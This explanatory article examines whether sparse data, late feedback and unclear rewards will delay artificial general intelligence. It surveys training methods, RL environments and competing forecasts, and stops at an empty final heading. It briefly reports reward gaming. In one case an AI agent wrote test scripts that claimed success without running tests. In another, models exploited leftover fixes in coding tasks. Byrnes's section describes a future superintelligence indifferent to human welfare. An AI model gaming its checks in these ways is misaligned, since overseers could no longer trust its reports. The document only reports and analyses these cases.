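# Sparse data, long tasks and unclear rewards as a barrier to artificial general intelligence

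## What makes a domain hard to learn from data

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, about as well as skilled people. The leading candidates are large language models, neural networks that developers train on enormous collections of text and then on practice tasks. These models have improved fastest in areas such as programming and mathematics, where examples are plentiful, many tasks are short and a machine can check the answer. Much valuable work, such as running a company or choosing research directions, lacks these advantages. People leave few records of how they do it, wait a long time to learn whether a choice was good, and may never agree on whether it was. Some researchers expect such work to delay AGI even as developers add data and computing power. Others expect developers to find ways around the problem fairly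 soon.

Two jobs illustrate the difference. One is fixing a bug in a program with unit tests, which are small programs that run a piece of the code and check whether it works correctly. The other is deciding which product a company should build.

### How developers train a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. The companies with the strongest ones publish little about their training data, so the clearest accounts come from developers who release their models openly. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a technical report from NVIDIA, describes the usual training sequence of pretraining, then imitation of demonstrations, then reinforcement learning.

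In pretraining, the model works through a very long stream of text and predicts each next token, a word or piece of a word. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make that token slightly more likely. NVIDIA did this on 20 trillion tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is already in the text, so pretraining on a domain requires only a lot of relevant text. Bug-fixing suits this unusually well because both the program and the repair are text. Product strategy also has a large literature, but of a different kind. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most tasks the available text consists of description, commentary and advice, with no record of the steps. He compares training on it to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games.

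The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, still trains the model to predict the next token, but the model now learns to imitate step-by-step records of a task. These records are called expert demonstrations when a skilled person produces them. For a bug fix, the record would show which files the programmer opened, what she suspected, what she changed and how she checked it. Such records can be expensive. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an article from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models as training data.

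Another model can also provide the demonstrations. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes fine-tuning mainly on the recorded work of other developers' models. A teacher model can normally demonstrate only what it can do. The K2 team partly got around that limit on coding tasks by letting an adviser model see the reference solution and the hidden tests, then give the solver hints on tasks it had failed. The share of tasks with at least one successful record rose from 54% to 73%. But the method needs a reference solution, which a company doesn't have when it is choosing a product.

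In reinforcement learning (RL) the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. One complete attempt is an episode. When a program does the scoring, by running tests or comparing answers, the method goes by the name of RL with verifiable rewards. The K2 team's version shows how little the learner has to go on. The model attempts the same task several times, attempt *i* earns a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, and the training program computes an "advantage" for it:

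*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of all the rewards) / standard deviation of all the rewards

Suppose the model tries to fix a bug 32 times and the tests pass 8 times, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in the passing attempts and lowers the probability of those in the failing ones. If all 32 attempts pass or all fail, the standard deviation is zero and the K2 team discards the group, because equal rewards give no basis for favoring one attempt over another.

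This stage therefore requires tasks where the model already succeeds occasionally and a checker that can distinguish better attempts from worse ones. It also requires many attempts. One batch in the K2 team's training on office work contained 2,048, while a company choosing its next product makes only one.

### Sparse data, late feedback and unclear rewards

A domain has sparse data when there are few usable records of people doing the work. For software, by contrast, the K2 team collected about 21 million pull requests (proposed changes to a program, with the discussion around them) from 2020 to 2024, keeping only those the programs' maintainers had accepted. Some add features instead of fixing bugs, so 21 million overstates the number of repairs. The team built roughly 64,000 RL environments (a task, a setting to attempt it in and a means of scoring it) that passed validation, and used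 the best 38,000 for training. It built them from only a sample of the collection, so these figures are not an upper limit.

Nothing on that scale exists for product decisions. *PHBench* (2026), a rough public substitute, is a benchmark that covers 67,292 launches on Product Hunt, a website where a community votes on new products. After 528 of those launches, fewer than one in a hundred, the company went on to raise a Series A round, usually its first large investment from venture capital funds. To imitate the founders, a learner would need to know which options they rejected and why, but the entries describe only the launch day.

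Feedback is late when it arrives long after the choice it evaluates. Long tasks, meaning those that take a skilled person a long time, tend to have late feedback, but short decisions can too. A programmer may spend an afternoon on a bug, but the tests usually finish within minutes of the last edit. By contrast, *PHBench* allows 18 months for the funding round to appear. *YC Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting which start-ups in the Y Combinator investment programme will do best, uses short-term signals because the usual measures of success take years to become available. Late feedback slows learning. Run one after another, five-minute tests can give about 100,000 results in a year, and far more if many copies run at once, whereas 18-month waits in sequence give only six results in a decade.

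Late feedback also makes it hard to work out which of many steps caused the result, a problem known as credit assignment. In the K2 formula, every token in a failed attempt has the same advantage, including tokens from sensible steps. According to Forethought, rewards in current RL usually arrive after hundreds or thousands of steps. A related quantity, effective horizon length, is how much experience a learner must process before it can tell whether a change to itself was an improvement, and it plays a large part in the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecasting model.

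A reward is unclear when no available procedure separates better attempts from worse ones in a way that people who know the work would accept. For bug fixes, the K2 team accepted an environment only if the test script failed on the original code and passed once the known repair was in place. The team still had to police the scripts, because the AI agent that wrote them often produced ones that reported success without running any real tests. But the team could define a valid test and screen for it.

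There are many ways to score a product decision, such as revenue, profit, users or funding raised, and they give conflicting results. *YC Bench* counts mentions in Google search, but a start-up can attract a lot of attention with a product it should never have built. None of these measures shows what the rejected product would have earned, which would be the most useful information for judging the decision. Much other work falls between the two jobs in how easily it can be scored. For office documents, the K2 team used 5,600 tasks and had a language model score the finished files against each task's criteria, which is often called a rubric reward.

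### How the difficulties combine

Sparse data, late feedback and unclear rewards often occur together, but a domain can have one without the others. A Go player may place a hundred stones or more before learning who won, so the feedback is late. But the rules clearly determine the winner, and a computer can play against itself to generate as many games as its operator's budget allows. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that the program AlphaZero mastered chess this way in four hours of training. The same learning algorithm also mastered Go. The delay in Go is long only when counted in moves, since a simulated game takes moments. Jokes are nearly the opposite case. Written jokes are plentiful and an audience reacts within seconds, but people disagree about what is funny, and a line that works in one room can fail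 in the next.

Running a company combines sparse data, long tasks and unclear rewards. Simulated companies largely remove the first and last difficulties, because they can be run repeatedly and scored by their final bank balance, but feedback still comes late. In *YC-Bench* (unrelated to the similarly named forecasting benchmark), He, Jain and colleagues (2026) had 12 models each make three attempts at running a simulated start-up for a year. Only three models consistently finished with more than the $200,000 they began with; the best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged $1.27 million. *CEO-Bench* (2026) uses a similar design, in which mistakes later lead to lost customers and a damaged reputation. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) studied a simulated wholesale business over 90 days and found that agents need separate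 abilities to recognise a delayed effect, act on it consistently, and adjust the surrounding decisions so that the response raises profit.

These results are only suggestive. The simulators used by He and colleagues and by *CEO-Bench* hide information as well as delaying it, so delay may not be the only cause of the poor scores. Developers have also released stronger models since He and colleagues published in April 2026. Finally, simulators make practice possible, and a model that does badly in one without practice might do well after it.

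The combination matters because developers usually overcome one difficulty by relying on the absence of another. If records are few but the reward is clear and quick to compute, the model can make its own data by trial and error, as AlphaZero did. If the reward is unclear but there are many good examples, the model can imitate them. Demonstrations also help when feedback comes late, because they show steps the learner would otherwise have to infer from a distant result. None of these methods works for choosing a product. The difficulties also make each other worse. Each complete record takes years to form, which keeps the records few, and over those years a recession, a rival or a change of management can affect the outcome as much as the original decision did.

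### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought, crediting Herbie Bradley, distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A shortage of quantity means the developer needs more of what it already has, such as more RL coding environments at the same level of difficulty. A shortage of quality means the developer needs examples of the same skills at a higher standard, such as expert step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems where the existing solutions are mediocre. A shortage of coverage means the skill is missing from the data. Forethought's example is a dataset that contains finished financial models in Excel but nothing that shows anyone building one.

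Bug-fixing data mostly falls short in quantity and quality, and a model developer can go back to the same repositories for more repairs or harder ones. But it also has a coverage gap, because a pull request preserves the change and the discussion but not the programmer's reasoning. The K2 team had a language model write the missing reasoning and wrapped it around the real code, which yielded 14.6 million documents. Although the reasoning was invented, it had to lead to a repair that a person had made.

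Product choice is hard to learn mainly because of gaps in coverage. A benchmark with ten times as many launches as *PHBench* would still contain no record of how the founders chose. Forethought counts RL environments as data, so on its definitions the lack of a usable checker for a skill can also be a gap in coverage. A large number of tokens is therefore weak evidence that a developer has the data it needs for a particular job.

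### What the dispute is about

People who call these domains a barrier to AGI may be making any of three claims, some much stronger than others.

The strongest claim is that the barrier is permanent. On this view, current training methods will never produce AGI, because some of the necessary skills will never yield enough examples or a usable score, and only a different way of learning would help. An objection is that people learn these skills from few examples and late feedback, so the information is enough for some learner. It may not be enough for a language model, which by Forethought's estimate trains on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime.

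A weaker claim is that the barrier delays artificial general intelligence by years, because the necessary data can be gathered only as fast as the world produces them. Reed holds a version of this view. He thinks developers will have to deploy AI throughout the economy to get the data they need, and he says he does not consider superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) impossible.

The weakest claim about the barrier is that money can remove it. Tom Davidson of Forethought told the publication Transformer that "The market economy will find a way," and Transformer reports that AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers.

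Suppose developers doubled their spending on data and kept the same learning methods. The effect would depend on whether the barrier is a cost, a delay or a permanent block. If it is a cost, AGI would come noticeably sooner. If it is a delay, the date would hardly move, because more money cannot shorten an 18-month wait to see how a market responds. If it is a permanent block, AGI would still never arrive. The standard in each case is a skilled person, who cannot reliably predict success. Most founders in *PHBench* did not reach a Series A round, and a model would only need to choose about as well as good founders do. In Transformer's reading, the two camps disagree far more about when AI will transform the world than about whether it will. One expects this within months of AI automating its own research, and the other allows five years, 20, or longer.

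## The case that the shortage will last

People who expect the shortage to last explain it in two ways. Some think that much of the necessary data does not exist yet. For example, nobody can know how customers will react to a new product until a company offers it for sale. Others blame the training methods, which need so many examples that even a well-documented skill is expensive to teach. A model that learned from as few examples as a person does would largely end the shortage if the methods are at fault, but if the data does not exist, the model would still have to try the work before it had anything to learn from.

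### Skills that nobody has recorded

Reed wrote *The Goodhart Singularity* in May 2026 to oppose the common expectation that superintelligence will soon follow in every field once AI systems take over AI research. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) put the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement. Reed does not contest such forecasts, but he denies that the automated researchers could then work out, without leaving the data centre, how to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a Fortune 500 company. His conclusion is about superintelligence, but his argument also bears on AGI because people already manage large companies.

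Reed starts from the premise that models become good at what they practise. As evidence, he points to their uneven abilities. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe, which would be odd if training raised a single general ability. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, which says one engineer spends a week on each environment to fix one failure observed in a frontier model. He thinks that if skills spread easily from task to task, AI companies would have shown it by now.

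This evidence is fairly thin. Paying for repairs one at a time suggests that transfer (improvement on tasks outside the training) is incomplete, but some may still be occurring. Reed allows that he may be mischaracterising RL, and he notes that Mechanize itself seems to expect RL to start generalising much as pretraining did around the time of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. One reader of the essay objected that generalisation may come suddenly. Small networks sometimes memorise their training examples for a long time before abruptly starting to get new ones right, an effect called grokking, and nobody knows where such a threshold would lie for a frontier model.

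Models also need material to practise on, and Reed thinks AI companies have it mainly for coding, since most other text only describes the work. His example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. He says Anthropic's model Claude writes compellingly about the game but isn't great at playing it, because training on advice favours text that looks like good advice, whether or not it would win. He also asks how good models would be at coding, with today's talent and computing power, if the internet had never existed. He guesses that people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours on it, and he thinks most kinds of work are in that position now. He calls his claim about what the companies hold "partly a guess", though he is fairly confident that none has data showing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort.

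Reed's main objection to relying on better algorithms is that they would not help where there is no data. If a new method made each example as useful as 1,000 are now, ten examples would be as useful as 10,000, but a model with no examples would still have nothing to learn from. He also doubts that algorithms have a strong record of letting models learn from less data.

The argument then depends on what counts as a relevant example. A first-time founder has never run a company, but she has worked in one, bought things, managed a budget and watched other businesses fail. If a model can use software projects and business history in the same way, its relevant data are scarce but well above zero, and greater sample efficiency would help a lot. The amount of relevant data is zero only if practice in one domain contributes nothing to another. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise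 about practice, which is the one for which Reed relies most on impressions.

### Why simulated practice might fail

Developers could also try to simulate the missing practice, but Reed expects automated researchers to have trouble telling whether a simulation teaches the right thing. He imagines a future Claude 8 trying to make Claude 9 better at becoming president of the United States. Claude 8 can write a test of this skill and train Claude 9 until its score rises, but only an election would show whether the test measures the skill. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An isolated AI could appear to approach superintelligence by raising its own benchmark scores, then fail outside the laboratory. Reed notes that even in coding, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

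A developer can partly guard against this by checking a simulator against past elections or product launches. Such checks would not remove Reed's other reason for doubt, which he calls both more fundamental and more speculative. He argues that some of the information a simulator would need does not exist until people make their choices. When a company considers a new product, its customers have never seen it, its rivals have not responded, and many buyers could not say what they would pay. A simulator has to guess at all this, and a model that practises in the simulator learns the guesses. Reed thinks even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator would have this problem.

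He describes the point as Hayekian, but admits that he is not entirely sure he understands it well. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge needed to run an economy, because it is scattered among millions of people who each know something about local conditions and their own wants. Market prices combine that knowledge without anyone having to collect it. In the AI version of the argument, the data centre takes the planner's place. Reed adds that Ludwig von Mises made the case against central planning before Hayek, in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, arguing that planners who abolished the market for factories, machines and materials would have no prices with which to compare the costs of different plans.

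But Hayek and Mises were criticising planners who would replace the market, whereas an AI company can leave the market running and learn from it. Prices are often public, and the company can often buy sales records. The AI version of their argument therefore depends on a stronger claim, that past behaviour is a poor guide to how people will respond to something new. That is plausible for a new kind of product, but much less so for another flavour of breakfast cereal. The claim also has little bearing on work whose success doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Finding out whether a drug slows Alzheimer's disease, for example, doesn't require a market, though it does require laboratories and clinical trials, which a data centre lacks.

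Reed illustrates the problem with Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning for each game, but his plans have almost no predictive value by the fifth minute. He expects the plans of an AI newly deployed from the data centre to fail in much the same way. The example is vivid but gives the claim little support, because a program could practise a board game by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did.

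A more serious objection is that people cope with unfamiliar situations by learning as they go, and an AI that could do this fast enough would not need to know everything before it was deployed. Reed replies that researchers could not perfect such an AI in isolation, because they would need a diverse set of real problems, like the one evolution had, on which to compare learning algorithms. But AI companies already have many problems from coding, mathematics, games and science, and they could withhold whole subjects from training to see how quickly a new algorithm learns them. It is unclear whether that range is wide enough, and the comparison with evolution doesn't settle the question.

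### Learning through deployment

If models need practice and developers can't simulate it, the models must get it by doing real work. Reed concludes that in most fields outside coding, the data for superintelligence will come only from deploying AI throughout the economy, to customers who agree to share what happens. He credits versions of this view to Herbie Bradley, whose three kinds of data shortage Forethought also uses. He quotes Bradley's warning against treating an AI company as "a black box separate from the world", and takes from him the idea that work may change as AI spreads. If models took over routine bookkeeping, for instance, accountants would move to other tasks, and the records needed to automate those tasks would not exist until after the first wave of automation.

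AI companies could handle deployment themselves. Reed suggests one might build factories and pay the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, or take over whole industries one at a time. He thinks this would still be slow and very expensive, so progress would depend on how quickly the company could get involved in the real economy.

If the argument is right, AI will improve field by field, roughly in the order that companies deploy it and collect the results, and automating AI research will not by itself bring sudden gains elsewhere. Organisations with detailed records of real work would also have more bargaining power than they realise. A model that learned to run businesses well without access to business records or customers would be strong evidence against the argument.

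Reed thinks the world will almost certainly not look normal in 50 years, but he expects superintelligence to arrive later and in a different form than current forecasts suggest. He considers a slow, public path great news, so he tells readers to discount his conclusions for wishful thinking. He recorded essentially the same argument in August 2026.

### Progress from more and better data

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Reed cites as an ally on deployment, attributes more of the problem to how models learn. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published in June, Patel (2026) argues that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more, better and more varied data. He doubts that sample efficiency, meaning how little data a model needs to reach a given level of skill, has improved much in the last few years.

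Patel reconciles a lasting data shortage with the recent success of reinforcement learning (RL) by treating RL as a way to manufacture data. The developer uses computing power to find successful attempts at a task, then trains the model on them much as it would on web pages. This works only if the model already succeeds occasionally, so he thinks developers also need large numbers of expert demonstrations in every field they care about.

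Patel recommends reading the job listings of Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply this material. They advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and management consultants to write market research. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who produce sample answers, write rubrics and explain their reasoning. He compares this to a person needing a couple of decades of courses, hundreds of teachers and millions of exercises to learn to polish a Word file. His estimate is rough, since he doesn't give a count of experts for any one skill.

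Patel also points to how quickly open models catch up. He cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, that they trail the best closed models by only four months. Rivals can copy data by sending questions to a closed model through its public interface and training on the answers, a method called distillation, but they cannot copy the model's architecture or training tricks that way. He reasons that rivals would take longer to catch up if these secrets were responsible for most of the progress.

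The inference is weaker than it looks, because distillation can copy a skill however the original model acquired it. If a breakthrough in algorithms improved one company's model, rivals could train on that model's answers too. The K2 team's reliance on other developers' models shows that distillation is useful, but it doesn't show what made those models good. Rivals may also catch up because researchers publish their methods and change employers.

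Research on training efficiency only partly supports Patel. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient in its use of computation between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran small-scale experiments that removed important innovations to see how much each had contributed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that others in the literature accounted for less than another tenfold. The combined gain is less than a hundredfold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

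MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the same work, attributes most of the gains in pretraining to innovations that help more as computation increases, rather than to data. Growth in computing power may therefore have caused much of what looked like progress in algorithms. The results also concern pretraining, but much of the expert data that Patel describes is used in later stages.

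The usual measures of software progress can't separate better algorithms from better data either. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of capability, whichever of the two causes it, and calls the common name, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) collects three estimates that this computation halves every six to eight months. That fall could come mostly from data, as Patel believes, or mostly from algorithms.

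Patel thinks inefficient learners can be very valuable, since a developer can spread the cost of teaching a common task over billions of uses. His view implies steady gains on common tasks that developers pay to cover, and much slower gains on jobs that involve unfamiliar problems every day. He counts software engineering among these jobs and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. The prediction depends on skills continuing to need separate data, which is close to what Reed assumes about practice. But Patel leaves open whether AI systems that learn inefficiently could discover how to learn efficiently.

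### Whether scale can make up for inefficient learning

Yarrow Bouchard is far more pessimistic about present methods, and in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under one in 1,000. Under Bouchard's strict definition, a system is generally intelligent only if it learns quickly from very little new data. A model that acquired its skills slowly could therefore do nearly all the cognitive work people do and still not qualify.

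The main example is AlphaStar, the AI company DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II. It first learned by imitating human games, because the game was too complex to learn from scratch, and then practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard compares this with a human professional, generously assuming that the player spent 16 hours a day on the game from birth to age 35. That comes to about 23 years of play, so the program needed more than 2,500 times as much practice, not counting the human games it imitated.

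The usual reply is to give the machine 2,500 times as much experience. Bouchard thinks this is impossible, partly for physical reasons. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates that scaling up RL for language models by the same factor again as developers already have would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world now generates in a year. This assumes that developers keep the same methods, and a more efficient learner would need less.

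Many of the necessary datasets are also missing. Almost no recordings or transcripts of psychotherapy exist, mainly because of privacy, and the same is true of closed-door negotiations in business and government. This shortage differs from the one in the Hayekian argument because the information does exist briefly, whenever a therapist sees a patient, but is rarely recorded. With consent and enough money, a developer could record some of it, though perhaps not thousands of times as much as a trainee therapist needs.

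Bouchard argues that even complete datasets would go out of date, because skilled work involves adapting to change. Some top StarCraft players have conjectured that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because it kept meeting the same small group of opponents, who learned how to beat it. If they are right, a program with fixed weights might win a best-of-five match in an afternoon but lose a best-of-100 match played over a month. Businesses face a similar problem when their competitors change prices.

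The essay's weakest claim is that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field. Models have since produced new results in mathematics, so the claim no longer holds. The forecast depends mostly on how quickly researchers can make learning more efficient. Bouchard accepts that data efficiency has improved over the last decade but expects it to remain far below that of humans over the next one. Yet the essay also says that nobody has any idea when researchers will solve learning from video, which it considers essential. That uncertainty is hard to reconcile with odds below one in 1,000.

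### A different kind of algorithm

Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems modelled on the brain, agrees that language models are the wrong kind of learner, but his conclusion is much more alarming. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) says they will never be able to found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, but he expects a different type of algorithm to do it. His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human brain. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and it has produced farming, science and rocket ships without modification. A person can learn industrial design, or how to operate an unfamiliar robot, without anyone preparing a special training programme with hundreds of experts. On this view, the shortage of data results from using the wrong algorithm.

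The brain shows that much more efficient learning is possible, but not that language models can't achieve it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes does not try to prove that they can't, but he gives reasons to think so in the discussion of a later post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). He considers a language model trained on text without linear algebra or anything derived from it. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail if a user put several linear algebra textbooks in the prompt and asked it to go beyond them.

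Byrnes's reason is that the model's weights do not change while it processes text. To write each token, the model passes the text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on what the earlier ones computed. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. Byrnes thinks the model has too few layers to build this chain of ideas from nothing, and it would have to do so again for every token. A student's brain changes as she studies, so a page she could not understand in the first week can be easy a month later.

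Another participant replied that the model can write notes. Once it has worked out what a matrix is, it can write a simple explanation for its early layers to use when it writes later tokens. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write the most helpful notes. Byrnes answered that notes, like the textbooks, are only more text in the prompt, and that no text could make eigenvectors clear in a single pass to a model that has never met linear algebra. Nobody has tested this claim. He found some support in the billions of dollars that companies spend on pretraining data and in the trouble models have with unusual private code, but both would also fit the milder view that models learn new concepts from a prompt slowly and badly. The other participant also suggested that automating AI research may not require much learning this deep, because the training data already contains the necessary concepts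 from statistics and computer science.

If Byrnes is right, slow progress with language models is weak evidence of how far away AGI is. He expects the new kind of algorithm to go from unimpressive to superintelligent in perhaps zero to two years, with at most about 30 person-years of research. He guesses that one consumer gaming graphics card would be enough to train a system with human-level ability. These numbers are guesses based largely on his opinions about what the brain computes. He thinks AGI itself is "probably 5–25 years" away.

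Byrnes thinks superintelligence will probably appear before anyone deploys the new algorithm, which is almost the opposite of a future in which AI has to learn each trade through years of public deployment. It would not begin with expert knowledge of every field, but it would learn what it needed faster than any person could. It would still have to wait the 18 months to find out whether a product succeeds in the market, as human founders do. He also expects such a system to have no concern for human welfare unless researchers first make a technical breakthrough in controlling its motives. Governments could do little to prevent this by monitoring large data centres, since he estimates that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system.

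## The case that the missing training tasks can be built

Byrnes expects a different algorithm to end the shortage. Other researchers would keep the language model and build the missing training tasks. They think companies can do this for most kinds of work, and that the supply depends mainly on how much engineering those companies pay for. Mechanize, a company founded by three former Epoch AI employees, gives the fullest version of this argument. It sells RL environments, so it stands to profit if AI developers accept the argument.

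### From an observed failure to a scored task

An environment often starts from something a frontier model does badly. Suppose a model often makes mistakes when turning raw sales data into a table of revenue by region. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI by early 2026, describe how a company might build practice for this. An engineer makes a working copy of Excel that the model can operate. Someone who knows the work writes the request, supplies the data and prepares a correct table, and a grading program checks the model's table against it. The same copy of Excel can support hundreds of other tasks.

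The builders then try the task on a current model. Several of the people interviewed wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One said a developer might drop a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. The builders also look for ways the model could cheat. In a coding task, a model can sometimes find the repair in a later version of the program that the engineer forgot to remove. One founder said that closing such loopholes takes many rounds.

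Coding environments are the easiest to produce in bulk. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) explains how SWE-rebench, a collection of coding tasks, was built. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster.) Its makers began with 450,000 pull requests and kept those that maintainers had accepted, that described the problem well and that added or changed tests. A language model read each program's files and wrote instructions for installing it. The makers then screened the tasks much as the K2 team did, by running the tests before and after the known fix. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in 20 of the original requests. Another method, SWE-smith, avoids much of this waste by inserting new bugs into working programs and keeping the ones that make an existing test fail.

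Most office work has no such archive, so people have to build more of each training task themselves. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, published in November 2026, gives the example of making good slides. A data supplier clones PowerPoint, then hires management consultants and designers to write a rubric for a good presentation and grade samples.

In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 start-ups selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees. Mercor and Surge now sell them alongside their expert data. AI developers also build their own, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

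### Mechanize's estimate of 10,000 years

*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares current reinforcement learning to language models before GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Before GPT-3, developers fine-tuned a separate model for each task. GPT-3, trained on a huge and varied body of text, could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize, expect something similar once developers train models in thousands of varied environments, though researchers disagree about how much such training improves performance on other tasks.

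They base their estimate of the practice needed on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. They say it trained on roughly 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, a person would need 50,000 hours to work through them, or 5.7 years without a break, which they round to six.

They then assume that the reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and that a developer wants to raise this a thousandfold to 6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, about as much as a frontier model's pretraining. If practice rises in proportion, the developer needs about 6,000 years of tasks, and they suggest 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude.

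Both starting figures now look wrong. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists only 26,000 maths prompts for reinforcement learning, along with 17,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. The 600,000 were worked answers for supervised fine-tuning, not all in maths. The computing figure comes from an Epoch AI article by Erdil (2025), which assumed 1,024 questions per training step and 64 attempts at each. DeepSeek's paper gives 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each, over 10,400 steps. The table below puts the published numbers into the same formulas, keeping Epoch AI's average of 4,000 tokens per attempt.

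| | Barnett and colleagues | Recalculated from DeepSeek's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 600,000 | about 80,000 |
| Human time at five minutes each | 5.7 years | 0.76 years |
| Computation for RL | 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP |
| Human time needed at 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | about 6,000 years | about 70,000 years |

The errors affect the estimate in opposite directions. DeepSeek used fewer tasks than Mechanize thought, but it also used about a hundred times less computation, so its training would have to be scaled up much more to match a pretraining budget. The new total is no more reliable than the old one. DeepSeek's step count implies about 208,000 distinct questions, which would raise the total to roughly 190,000 years. Longer attempts, or more attempts at each task, would lower it because they use more computation without requiring more tasks.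 Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how future developers will set these numbers.

The years in this calculation also count all 24 hours of every day. At 2,000 working hours a year, 10,000 such years equal about 44,000 years of ordinary employment. Barnett and colleagues compare their total with large software projects such as the game GTA V, which they say took on the order of 10,000 years of human effort. If that figure counts working years, as estimates of staff time usually do, the comparison understates the job by a factor of about four.

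### Rebuilding software that already exists

Nobody could write that many tasks from scratch, so Barnett and colleagues propose replication training. The model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a new one that behaves exactly the same way. The original program provides the correct answers, so the grader only has to compare how the two programs behave. Early tasks might use small tools that encrypt files, and later ones could use websites, professional software and games.

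Training a model to copy existing software is attractive because the internet is full of it, much as it was full of text for pretraining. Some of these tasks would take people months, and the model would have to follow instructions precisely, notice its own earlier mistakes and keep going after setbacks. But thorough tests take a lot of engineering to write, and programmers rarely need an exact copy of existing software, except when they replace an old system or move a program to a different kind of computer.

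Replication training handles long tasks much better than unclear goals, because somebody has already decided what the program should do. A company choosing its next product still has to make that decision. Barnett and colleagues themselves doubt that the method will lead to full automation. They think it could produce systems that complete very complex software projects from precise designs but still can't manage or plan well outside software. They hope it will serve as a bridge to a later method.

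Mechanize's founders are also fairly cautious about timing. Barnett expects training agents that can do any job on a computer to take 10 to 20 years, and Besiroglu and Erdil expect 20 to 30, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*.

Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) concede in *Sweatshop data is over* that a simple scoring script can't tell whether an AI would make an effective lawyer. For such work, they want full-time specialists to spend months building environments that imitate the job closely and reward good work accurately. Reed's objection applies here, because the builders would have to know how judges, clients and opposing lawyers would respond to an argument that nobody has made before.

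### Why inefficient training can still pay

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that reinforcement learning wastes a lot of computation because a model may write thousands or millions of tokens for each score it receives. Developers can accept this because they train the model once and then run as many copies as they like.

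Patel grants the point and illustrates it in *The data black hole at the center of AI* with a person who had to read every public program on the website GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train her, because she could work on only one project at a time. A model that needs as much training can still be a good investment, because it can work on many projects at once.

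Whether a skill is worth the cost of training depends on how often customers use it. If a developer spends $100 million on teaching a model to file expense reports and customers use the skill a billion times, training adds ten cents to the cost of each report. For a skill that costs as much to teach but is used only 10,000 times, training adds $10,000 per use, and for many jobs customers would do better to hire an expert. The argument is strongest for common tasks. It also assumes that the training works. Many companies would pay for a model that chose products well, but spreading the cost over all of them doesn't help a developer who has no way to score the choices.

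### What developers pay

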